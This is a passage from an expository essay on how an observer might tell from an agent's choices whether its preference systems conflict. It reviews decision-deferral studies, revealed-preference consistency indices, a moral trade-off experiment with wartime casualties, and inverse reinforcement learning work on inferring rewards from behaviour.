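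The two theories predict different results in this experiment. Both groups could choose the 65% chance of $15, so the best option in the first group was at least as good as the best in the second. People who wanted only the most valuable option would have had no more reason to pay for another gamble in the first group than in the second. But Tversky and Shafir found that people were more likely to postpone a decision, look for alternatives or take a default option when the choice involved more conflict, and that adding or improving options could increase this tendency.

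People postpone choices for reasons other than conflict, so postponement alone doesn't show that an agent's preferences conflict. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) reviews several of these reasons. Suppose each option has two equally important features. One pair of options scores (7, 3) and (3, 7) on them, and a second pair scores (6.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 6.5). Both pairs have the same trade-off between features, but people postpone more often with the second pair because its options are worse. They also postpone less when one option is much better overall, as with (7.5, 3.5) against (2.5, 6.5), even though there is still a trade-off.

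Bhatia and Mullett explain such effects with a time limit. In their model, a person gathers evidence about the options until one is far enough ahead, and postpones the choice if that takes too long. The model predicts a link between how long people take and how often they postpone, which their own experiment confirmed. An agent could run out of time because two strong preferences conflict, or because it sees little merit in either option.

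Dhar (1997) attributes some postponement to uncertainty about one's own preferences. People were more likely to postpone a choice when the options were close in attractiveness, but this effect weakened when they had first practised trading the options' features against money. The practice may have helped them decide how much each feature was worth to them, though cost and quality would still have conflicted.

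A later team reexamined the published data and ran 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants. The results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate, and the team concluded that showing a robust link between conflict and postponement would take further research. For now, whether an agent postpones a choice is only weak evidence of whether its preferences conflict.

### Keeping the evidence on each side separate

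A more direct approach is to let people say that they can't decide. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study what observers lose by forcing an answer. They want to learn how one person thinks an automated system should make decisions, such as who should receive a donated kidney. In their model, the person has several *priorities*. Each priority is a preference system with its own weight and its own complete ranking of the possible decision rules. For a runaway trolley that must hit one of two groups, the priorities might be to save as many people as possible, to save one's family, and to avoid harming some social groups disproportionately.

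Bradley-Terry reduces each question to one difference in score. Flanigan and Si instead add up the weighted evidence for each option separately. They call the sum of the two totals *valence* and the difference between them *decisiveness*. The person's state then depends on two thresholds:

- If the valence is below its threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If the valence is high enough and the difference is a large enough share of it, the person has a decisive preference.
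- If the valence is high enough but the difference is too small a share of it, the person is in conflict.

The table applies these rules to three invented cases, with both thresholds at 0.25.

| Choice of what to save | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Valence | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One's mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
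| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| 1,000 strangers or ten | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Decisive |

The first two cases have the same difference, so at the noise level Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, a Bradley-Terry chooser would pick the mother 62% of the time in one and the sandwich 62% of the time in the other. An observer can't use those forced answers to distinguish the two cases. Flanigan and Si prove that the usual scoring models, including Bradley-Terry, are exactly the special case of their own model in which both thresholds are zero and each priority can judge every question on its own.

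Their definition of "conflict" is narrower than the one used for the conflict rate. In the third case, some evidence favours saving the ten, so at least two priorities are opposed. The model still classes the case as decisive because the evidence for saving the thousand is so much stronger. With a threshold of 0.25, a person is in conflict only when neither side has more than 62.5% of the evidence. An observer who counted these states would count only the conflicts that are hard to settle.

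### Priorities that single questions miss

Some priorities concern the pattern of decisions and can't be judged one decision at a time. Suppose a rule must give each of two equally useful goods to Ana or Ben, and a person wants neither of them to go without. The first good should then go to whoever isn't getting the second. If the person is asked about the first good without being told who gets the second, the arguments for Ana and Ben are equally strong and cancel out.

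Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such questions can reveal how much weight a priority like this has. The person might give 90% of the weight to sharing and 10% to family, and Ana might be a relative. Sharing has no effect on the answers, so the observer sees only the preference for family and recommends giving both goods to Ana. By the person's own weights, the recommended rule scores 0.10, while the best rule scores 0.95. The answers contain no sign that the two priorities conflict over whether Ana should get both goods.

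The observer can misread other priorities too. Suppose the person wants Ana to get 55% of the goods and Ben 45%. With two goods, the closest split is one each. But the person thinks leaving Ana with nothing would be slightly worse than leaving Ben with nothing, and so slightly favors Ana when considering each good separately. The observer again concludes that Ana should get everything.

Such priorities can also make a person look inconsistent. Flanigan and Si point out that when no scoring model fits someone's answers, the person may be thinking about the whole rule while the observer asks about single cases. The observer might mistake the resulting answers for noise. People could answer the question if the observer described what happens in the other cases or asked them to compare whole rules.

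### Letting people report indecision

*Indecision* is the absence of a settled answer, whether from conflict or indifference. To see whether people show it, Flanigan and Si went through transcripts of 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three choices. They looked for signs such as hedging, going back and forth, and saying that the choice was hard. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of their three choices. People also hedge out of politeness or habit, so eight is probably the better estimate of how many found the choices hard.

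Flanigan and Si's results on learning from such answers all come from simulations. One program simulated a person choosing among candidates with five features, each representing one priority. Another program, the learner, selected questions predicted to be informative and estimated the weight of each priority. Flanigan and Si repeated this for 40 randomly drawn sets of weights.

In the first set of simulations, the simulated person had to pick an option every time. The learner assumed that these choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, but they departed from it whenever the person was indecisive. The table shows how much worse the resulting decisions were than the best available ones, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options.

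| What the simulated person did when indecisive | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like himself or herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced answers may be good enough for someone who only wants mostly sensible decisions. The estimated weights were less accurate, with errors between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. In the middle row's simulations, which resemble what Slovic's participants did with their gift packages, the learner overestimated the weight of the person's top priority in 38 of 40 runs. That error is serious for measuring conflict because it makes a person who is often torn look like someone with one dominant concern.

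The second set of simulations compared learners that used reports of indecision, discarded the questions that produced it, or forced an answer. The forced answers were an ideal case in which the person followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. These are the results with both thresholds at 0.4.

| Method | Average loss after 25 questions | Error in the weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
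| Use reports of conflict and indifference | 0.03% | 0.014 |
| Force an answer | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| Discard indecisive answers | 1.8% | 0.34 |

Reports of conflict help because they are precise. An answer of "Ana" shows only that the evidence favours her by some amount, while a report of conflict shows that the two sides are nearly balanced. Discarding the reports removes the most difficult cases, and the learner may then never find the right weights. With thresholds of 0.6, the error after 100 questions was 0.62 when the learner discarded the reports and 0.012 when it used them. However, forced answers did better than reports when the thresholds were so high that the person was indecisive about nearly everything.

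Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the simulated person reports indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real people might claim indecision to save effort. The advantage may also shrink if the observer asks questions at random instead of choosing them for what the answers would reveal. The learner also started with a list of the person's five priorities, which no observer of Ruth can count on having.

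In the simulations, a single "can't decide" button was enough for estimating the weights. The learner did almost as well with it as when the person could say whether the indecision came from conflict or indifference. An observer who wants to count conflicts does need that distinction, and should either offer separate buttons for conflict and indifference or follow each report of indecision with a sweetened version of the same choice.

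## Whether inconsistent choices measure conflict

An observer who has only a record of an agent's choices can measure how far they depart from any single preference ordering, rather than look for the smallest number of orderings that fit. Economists have several such measures, mostly designed for data on consumer purchases. These measures don't reliably show whether an agent's preference systems conflict, because an agent with only one system can choose inconsistently, and an agent whose systems conflict all the time can still choose consistently.

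### Two purchases that no ordering explains

Suppose Ruth spends £10 a week on apples and pears to make jam. In the first week, apples cost £1 a kilo and pears £2, and she buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. In the second week, the prices are swapped and she buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears, so in both weeks she buys more of the fruit that costs more.

At the first week's prices, the second week's fruit would have cost £8. Ruth could have bought it and spent the other £2 on more fruit, so her choice reveals that she prefers the first week's fruit. In the second week, the first week's fruit would have cost £8, so her choice that week reveals the opposite preference.

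The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, rules out such loops. One bundle is revealed at least as good as another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more. GARP requires that if a chain of these comparisons ranks bundle A at least as good as bundle B, the agent never buys B when A is strictly cheaper. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) sets out Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if a utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain them all. The theorem has to assume that the agent wants more, because indifference between all bundles could explain any purchases.

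An agent can also pass because it had little chance of failing the test. If Ruth had £10 one week and £20 the next, at similar prices, she probably couldn't have afforded the second bundle in the first week, in which case her choices couldn't have contradicted each other. Echenique, Lee and Shum warn in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* that the test is weak when spending varies much more than prices do.

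### Four measures of inconsistency

*Afriat's efficiency index* is the largest share of an agent's spending that an observer can count without finding a contradiction. If the observer counts 90% of Ruth's £10, each purchase still reveals a preference over the other bundle, because that bundle cost £8 and the observer counts £9. At 80%, the observer counts only £8, which doesn't exceed the other bundle's cost, so the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8, and a perfectly consistent agent scores 1.

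At least two interpretations of a score below 1 don't require a second preference system. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets the score as wasted money, so Ruth could have one settled preference ordering and overspend by up to a fifth in pursuing it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, mention that the agent might instead be unable to tell similar bundles apart.

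The *money pump index* is the share of Ruth's spending that a trader could extract from her as profit. The trader buys the first bundle at the second week's prices, for £8, and sells it to her at the first week's prices, for £10. Doing the same with the other bundle, with the weeks swapped, brings the total profit to £4. Ruth has spent £20, so the index is 4/20, or 0.2.

The two indices can lead to opposite conclusions. Echenique and colleagues construct a loop of three purchases. The first two bundles each cost exactly as much as the next bundle in the loop would have, while the third cost far more than the first would have (1 against 0.01 in one version). Counting very slightly less than all the spending breaks the loop at one of the ties, so Afriat's index is 1, the same as for a consistent agent. The money pump index adds up the differences and is 0.83.

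Both of these indices need prices, and Ruth's choices about honesty and kindness don't have any. Two other measures work for any menu. The *Houtman-Maks index* is the largest share of choices that one ordering can explain, which is 50% for the two fruit purchases. Apesteguia and Ballester's *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* defines the *swaps index*, which also reflects how bad each unexplained choice is. For a given ordering, the observer counts how many available options rank above the one the agent picked, and averages this over all the choices. The index is the lowest average across all orderings.

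Ruth's Saturdays show how the swaps index differs from the Houtman-Maks index. The ordering walk, film, concert explains her three choices between two outings, but not her choice of the film from the full menu, where she passed over one better option, the walk. No ordering does better, so her swaps index is one passed-over option divided by four choices, or 0.25. If she had picked the concert from the full menu, she would have passed over two better options, and the index would be 0.5. The Houtman-Maks index is 75% in both cases.

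### When preference systems take turns

Conflict can produce violations if different preference systems determine the agent's choices on different occasions. Suppose Ruth likes jam with twice as much pear as apple, and her father likes it with twice as much apple as pear. In some weeks she buys fruit to suit her own taste, and in others she buys it to suit his, out of kindness. Either way, she spends the full £10 and keeps to the chosen recipe.

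| Winner in week 1 | Winner in week 2 | Week 1 (apples, pears) | Week 2 (apples, pears) | Violates GARP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Taste | 2 kg, 4 kg | 2.5 kg, 5 kg | No |
| Kindness | Kindness | 5 kg, 2.5 kg | 4 kg, 2 kg | No |
| Kindness | Taste | 5 kg, 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg, 5 kg | No |
| Taste | Kindness | 2 kg, 4 kg | 4 kg, 2 kg | Yes |

Taste and kindness favour different purchases in both weeks of every row, but only the last row contains a violation. It occurs when each system determines the purchase in the week its main fruit is more expensive. In the third row, each system determines the purchase in the week its main fruit is cheaper, so the purchases look like those of a shopper responding to prices.

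A longer record is more likely to reveal the alternation. If the prices kept switching for ten weeks and a coin toss decided which system won each week, the chance of at least one violation would be 94%. So inconsistency can be good evidence that something is varying, provided the observer sees enough choices and the prices change in ways that can reveal the variation.

The size of the inconsistency is still a poor measure of how often the systems conflict. Suppose they conflict every week over 52 weeks, and each set of prices applies in half of those weeks. If kindness wins only once, in a week when apples are expensive, Afriat's index is 0.8. If kindness wins in half the weeks at each set of prices, the index is still 0.8, because it depends only on the contradiction that is hardest to remove, not on how many there are. The Houtman-Maks index does change, from 98% to 75%, but this reflects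 how evenly the wins are split between the two systems, which conflict equally often in both cases.

In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman explain choices, whether consistent or not, as a compromise among conflicting preferences that the agent holds at the same time. They infer these preferences from the choices, but usually more than one set of preferences fits the same choices, as with the orderings behind Ruth's Saturdays.

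### A steady compromise passes every test

Suppose Ruth decides to make all her jam with equal parts apple and pear, so she buys 3⅓ kilos of each in both weeks. Each time, she would prefer more pear for its taste and more apple out of kindness, so the conflict remains. But her purchases satisfy GARP, with an efficiency index of 1 and a money pump index of 0. The shopper who trades the size of a loaf against its price at a fixed rate also chooses consistently despite a conflict. For the same reason, the coherent answers of large language models don't show that their preferences are free of conflict.

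The best evidence that people behave like this in serious cases comes from an experiment on moral judgement. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people how a country certain to win a war should end it. Fighting on with conventional weapons would kill millions of soldiers, about half from each side. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner, and the more civilians it killed, the fewer soldiers would die.

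In one scenario, participants chose the outcome that felt morally right from five options:

- 6 million soldiers and no civilians die;
- 5 million soldiers and 1 million civilians die;
- 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians die;
- 2 million soldiers and 3 million civilians die;
- no soldiers and 4 million civilians die.

The first and last options each satisfy one value completely and neglect the other. The three in between are compromises. The 21 scenarios varied in the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed (from 1.17 to 7). Fifteen offered at least one compromise.

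This design lets researchers apply GARP to moral judgements. The lives of civilians and soldiers replace the apples and pears, and the number of soldiers who die for each civilian spared acts as the price. A participant who spares many civilians when many soldiers die for each one, but few civilians when few soldiers die for each one, can violate the axiom as Ruth did.

The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults in 2016 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant went through the 21 scenarios twice. In one version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers in both armies had been drafted against their will. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

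Compromises were common, with 71% of participants choosing at least one. Most participants were also perfectly consistent.

| Version | All participants with no violations | Those who compromised, with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups unwilling | 71% | 59% |
| Civilians supported the war | 77% | 64% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 78% | 58% |

At most about 1% of simulated participants who answered at random had no violations, and their median was 61 out of a possible 152. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated participants whose answers to each scenario had the same distribution as the real ones but were unrelated across scenarios. These simulated participants had a median of 45 violations. Responding sensibly to the number of lives at stake was therefore not enough to make a set of answers consistent.

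The figures for people who compromised matter most here, because anyone who always picks the same extreme automatically has no violations. That person may care about only one of the two groups and so have no conflict, while someone who compromises has apparently given weight to both. In every scenario, sparing more civilians meant losing more soldiers, so the two concerns ranked the options in opposite orders. A participant who cared about both therefore had a conflict rate of 100%, but more often than not had no violations. The researchers didn't measure how torn anyone felt, but a count of violations can't distinguish a consistent participant who cared about both groups from one who cared only about civilians.

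### Weighing values or taking turns

The experiment also tested whether the two values took turns determining people's choices. The psychologist Joshua Greene's *dual-process model* explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional reaction against doing harm and slower reasoning that adds up lives. Greene had speculated that the emotional reaction can't be traded off against other values. Guzmán and colleagues argued that people would then choose only extremes. If the reaction occurred unpredictably from one scenario to the next, switching between extremes would produce a median of about 45 violations. The actual median was zero, even among people who compromised.

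Some participants switched between the extremes without ever compromising. In the version with both groups unwilling, 53% of them had no violations either. For example, a person who spares the civilians unless each death would save at least three soldiers follows a single ordering with a fixed rate of exchange. Switching sides therefore does not by itself show that an agent lacks a settled way of weighing two values.

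Greene replied that his model does not deny that people can make compromise judgements. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the model still has no mechanism for making compromises consistent. They think the mind has a trade-off system that gives each possible outcome a level of rightness and selects the best one available.

The consistency of the answers is weaker evidence for that mechanism than Guzmán and colleagues suggest. They claim that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP, but always choosing the point halfway between the two extremes would do so, apart from the effects of rounding to whole millions. An agent with a single utility function, the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, would also choose that point. A participant could therefore have satisfied GARP by clicking near the middle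 of every list.

The participants can't all have followed the halfway rule, because the average share of soldiers they wanted to save rose with the number saved per civilian instead of staying at a half. But the example shows that consistent choices can come from careful weighing or from a simple habit. Either way, conflict doesn't necessarily make choices inconsistent.

Combining choices from different situations can mislead, as the two versions of the dilemma show. When the soldiers had volunteered, the average answers implied a weight of 0.80 on civilians' lives and 0.20 on soldiers'. The weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Between versions, 78% of participants changed at least some of their judgements, and most of them were perfectly consistent within each version. An observer who pooled all 42 answers could find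 violations that came from a reasonable response to who had consented to the war.

### Violations without conflict

A single slip can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Guzmán and colleagues took participants who had no violations and changed one of each participant's 21 answers at random. Only about 38% of these simulated participants still had no violations. The median was one or two, but in the version with both groups unwilling, the 5% with the most violations had 23 or more. One odd choice can contradict many others, so the number of violations doesn't show how many mistakes an agent made.

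Before treating violations as evidence of a second preference system, an observer can simulate an agent with one preference ordering and a plausible rate of slips. If the real agent has no more violations than the simulated one, slips are enough to explain its violations. This check requires an estimate of how often the agent slips, which the observer can get by repeatedly asking easy questions, such as a choice between £5 and £10.

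Apesteguia and Ballester list several sources of error, including lack of attention, miscalculation, misunderstanding the situation and a trembling hand. They prove that the swaps index can recover the agent's true ordering despite many of these errors. The ordering with the fewest swaps is the true one if, for any two options, the agent picks the better one more often than the worse one over all the menus that contain both. The result can fail when the agent often doesn't notice its best options, since it may then rarely pick them.

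The proof assumes that the agent has one true ordering, so it can't show that there is only one. If Ruth picks a walk over a film 90 times out of 100, her swaps index is 0.1, whether she chose the ten films by mistake or because of a second preference system. Apesteguia and Ballester interpret the index as a measure of the welfare an agent loses through inconsistent choices. But if Ruth chose the films because of a second preference system, she may have lost nothing by seeing them.

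Errors in the data can make consistent choices appear to violate GARP. Echenique and colleagues examined two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households and found that 396 of them (80%) violated GARP. The violations were mostly small, with a money pump index of around 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. The researchers had shelf prices but didn't always know what a household had paid, and they couldn't rule out price errors as the explanation for the violations. Their failure to rule this out is only weak evidence that the households were consistent, because the test they used tends to miss real violations.

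A household can also contain several people, so its inconsistencies might come from disagreements between them. Echenique and colleagues found more severe violations in smaller households, however, so disagreement was probably not the main cause. Poorer, older and less educated households also had more severe violations, but these could reflect differences in attention, data accuracy or the difficulty of the choices, so none of these comparisons identifies a conflict within one person.

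If inconsistency reflected a general tendency to be in conflict, the same people should be inconsistent in different settings. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They compared how consistent each customer was in two years of meat and vegetable purchases with how consistent they were in an experiment, which involved 22 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The two did not correlate on any of the four indices they used.

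In a second experiment, 302 customers made decisions about risk, food and sharing money, and their scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated. The setting seems to matter a lot. Choices in the supermarket were more random than in the experiments, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. In the experiments, consistency depended on practice, rules of thumb and cognitive ability.

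Conflict may still contribute to these results, since a person might be torn about food but not about money. But practice and discounts can change a consistency score without changing what anyone values, so an observer who uses the score as evidence of conflict has to measure those influences separately, in the same setting and for the same person.

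## What choices alone cannot establish

Suppose Ruth never makes a mistake when choosing, never changes her mind and has chosen from every menu an observer could offer. Her choices then fit one ordering perfectly, and her choices among lotteries show how large the gaps between her utilities are, but the observer still can't tell from them whether her preference systems conflict.

### One total, many pairs of parts

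The argument for this has four premises:

1. The agent has two preference systems, and each assigns a utility to every option.
2. The agent adds the two utilities and picks the option with the highest total, *U*.
3. The observer sees only what the agent picks.
4. Nothing else restricts what the two utilities can be.

The first three premises imply that everything the observer sees depends only on *U*. For any function *g* that assigns a number to each option, the utilities *U*/2 + *g* and *U*/2 - *g* also add up to *U*, because *g* cancels out. Under the fourth premise, two systems with these utilities are as acceptable as any other pair, so the choices fit every *g* equally well.

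Suppose *U*(*x*) = 2 and *U*(*y*) = 0. If *g* is zero everywhere, both systems value *x* at 1 and *y* at 0, so they agree. If *g*(*x*) = 5 and *g*(*y*) = 0, one system values *x* at 6 and the other values it at -4, while both still value *y* at 0. The agent picks *x* in both cases, even though the two systems are strongly opposed in the second.

With more options, the same choices can fit a wide range of conflict rates. Suppose Ruth's total utilities are 8 for a walk, 4 for a film and 0 for a concert.

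| *g* (walk, film, concert) | First system | Second system | Opposed comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 4, 5, 2 | 4, -1, -2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0, 4, 0 | 4, 6, 0 | 4, -2, 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 12, 6, 0 | -4, -2, 0 | 3 of 3 |

The systems disagree about two options whenever *g* differs between them by more than half as much as *U* does. So for any finite list of options, some *g* makes the systems disagree about every pair. Observing choices between lotteries doesn't help, because the expected value of *g* cancels out too. Ambrus and Rozen needed an unlimited number of selves to explain any possible choices. This argument uses only two, and it holds even when the choices are perfectly consistent and the observer knows the rule that combines them.

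The fourth premise is the easiest to give up. Suppose we know that one of the shopper's concerns depends only on the size of a loaf and the other only on its price. Any other way of splitting the same total utility between them adds some amount to the true utility of the first concern and subtracts it from that of the second. This amount can't vary with price, or the first concern would depend on price, and it can't vary with size, or the second would depend on size. It must therefore be the same for every loaf, so it doesn't change any comparison. An observer can separate the two concerns this way if the shop sells enough combinations of size and price. But the observer has to know beforehand what each concern depends on, and the method won't work for honesty and kindness, because they often respond to the same features of what Ruth says.

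### When the weights shift

The second premise fails if the weights on the two systems change with the circumstances, because the choices then don't all follow from a single total. For the systems that value *x* at 6 and -4, equal weights give a total of 2, and the agent picks *x*. If the second system counts double, the total is 6 - 8 = -2, and the agent picks *y*.

Two systems that both value *x* at 1 could never produce this reversal, because if both favour *x*, so does every total with positive weights. A reversal is therefore evidence of an opposed pair, provided that only the weights changed and neither was negative. The systems conflict on at least as many comparisons as reverse, and possibly more, since the weights may never have shifted far enough to reverse the others. In the example, the agent switches to *y* only if the second system's weight is more than one and a half times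 the first's.

An observer who knows the weights and can put both totals on one scale can work out how much each system values *x*. Doubling the second system's weight lowered the total from 2 to -2, so that system must value *x* at -4 and the first must value it at 6.

Showing that only the weights changed is harder, because a reversal can occur without any conflict. The diner who ordered steak when frog's legs were on the menu had changed his beliefs about the kitchen. The vegan who eats his mother's chicken may regard it as a different outcome from chicken at home.

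### What an agent wants and how well it plans

The argument so far has assumed that the agent picks what it values most. Real agents don't always do this, so an observer has to infer both what the agent wants and how well it plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

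An agent can be described by a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's biases and limitations. Even if an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, every reward function fits that behaviour under some planner. This is because there is always a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

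Suppose Ruth goes out every time a friend asks. One possible explanation is that she wants to go out and plans well. Another is that she wants to stay in but reliably does the opposite of what would serve her. A third is that she wants nothing at all and goes out from habit. All three fit her choices, although the last two are absurd.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their argument against relying on it runs as follows:

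1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few short operations turn the behaviour into an absurd pair, such as a reward of zero for everything and a planner that always produces that behaviour.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing the sign of a reward function, and making the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

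By the last step, a sensible account of Ruth and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Reversing the whole account wouldn't affect her conflict rate, because if honesty and kindness both swap their likes and dislikes, they are still opposed wherever they were before. Reversing only one system does affect it. An agent that adds its systems' values, with *x* valued at 6 and -4, makes the same choices as an agent that subtracts the second value from the first, with *x* valued at 6 and 4. The systems conflict in the first agent but agree in the second, which perversely works against one of them. To rule out the second account, an observer has to assume that liking an outcome counts in its favour.

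Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge as a weakness that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Ruth is a single symbol. Their result covers languages that can express the basic operations briefly, including the common ones.

They conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence about human bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include many such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A reader who expects psychologists to find a compact theory of bias could reject the conjecture, but would still have to deal with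 the reversed account, which doesn't depend on it.

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann respond to this objection by arguing that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and cannot be learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer what someone wants.

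### Partial identification

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much an observer can learn once such an assumption is in place. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer infers a reward function from behaviour, using a *behavioural model* that specifies how an agent with a given reward function would act. In one such model the agent always acts optimally, and in another it chooses better actions more often, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. Several reward functions usually remain possible, so the reward function is only *partially identifiable*. Skalse and Abate work out which ones remain under each of the common models, and how far a model can depart from the truth before the conclusions go wrong.

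Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that watching an agent in several environments can narrow down the possible rewards. In the same year, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. But Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that being wrong about which options the agent had can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference. An observer who doesn't know whether Ruth considered giving her full opinion of the play has this problem.

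This work accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's point that the observer needs an assumption about planning, and examines how accurate that assumption has to be. This is probably the more useful question, because nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people decide. But the ambiguity about *g* remains. Even if the observer watched Ruth in enough environments to recover *U* exactly, *U* could still be split into two systems in as many ways as before.

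An observer can apply the same approach to conflict, though, by reporting every conflict rate that fits the observed choices. For Ruth's three outings, the range is 0–100%. If the observer then sees her preference between the walk and the film reverse, and assumes that only the weights changed, the range narrows to 33–100%.

### Modelling temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) show in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* what more detailed assumptions about planning can achieve. Their agents walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but it passes a donut shop and she eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café.

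Their explanation uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward's value by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the discounting. Suppose *k* is 1 and delays are in days. Then $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so the agent prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the agent prefers the $110. When the 30th day comes, the agent switches to the $100. Alice's preferences reverse in the same way without her foreseeing it, while Beth foresees the reversal and so stays away from the donut shop.

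The program models many possible agents, which differ in how much they like each place, which places they believe are open, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own temptation and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each agent is to take the observed route, then combines this with its starting assumptions to estimate how probable that agent is.

In one test, an agent ate at a donut shop on two trips and took the detour to the café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise.

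Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. They report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers, so the margin should be nearer 14. With either margin, the true figure could be 50%.

Other experiments give the model somewhat better support. In one, 120 people saw earlier trips suggesting that Alice or Beth liked the café, then rated explanations of her route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another experiment, people saw a single trip, without knowing what the agent believed, and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also scored those two higher. But the agents are invented,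 so they have no true preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

The example also shows that whether we count a conflict can depend on an assumption about planning. The program gives Alice one utility function and explains her change of plan by discounting. An observer could instead treat appetite and health as separate preference systems, with appetite gaining weight as she nears the donut shop, and predict the same lunch. Beth may have taken her detour just because she wanted noodles, if the noodle shop on her route was closed and she didn't know it. So the detour doesn't establish conflict either, although it looks like clearer evidence because it makes her walk farther.

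### Changing goals in mice

Evans and colleagues had only a few steps to work from. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues collected far more data by leaving mice in a branching maze overnight. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), Ashwood, Jha and Pillow used those recordings to estimate how the animals' goals changed during a trip. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink at a port in the maze, while the other ten were not short of water and had no port in their maze.

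Their model uses several *goal maps*, each of which gives a reward to every place in the maze. The reward for being at place *s* at time *t* is

*r*ₜ(*s*) = Σ *α*ₖ,ₜ *u*ₖ(*s*)

where *u*ₖ(*s*) is the value of place *s* on map *k*, and *α*ₖ,ₜ is the weight on that map at time *t*. This looks like a set of preference systems with shifting weights. It rests on several assumptions:

- a few maps are enough, and the maps themselves don't change;
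- the weights change gradually;
- rewards depend only on where the mouse is;
- the mouse plans ahead and usually, but not always, makes the better move;
- the trips analysed together follow a similar course over time.

To meet the last condition, Ashwood and colleagues used a program to select similar trips, which gave them 200 for the thirsty mice. They fitted the model to 160 and tested its predictions on the other 40. Two maps worked about as well as more. One had a high reward at the water port and the other had a high reward at home. Home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. The model predicted the mice's moves much better than methods that assume one fixed reward function. It also recovered the correct maps and weights from simulated animals whose goals the researchers had chosen. However, they also used held-out trips to choose settings such as the number of maps,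 which can make a model's predictions look better than they would on entirely new data.

Ashwood and colleagues point out that some things remain unidentified. Adding a constant to every reward at a given moment changes nothing, and neither does doubling a map while halving its weight. A third ambiguity follows from the formula, and it matters more for conflict. Let *W* and *H* be the water and home maps, with weights *w* and *h*. Then

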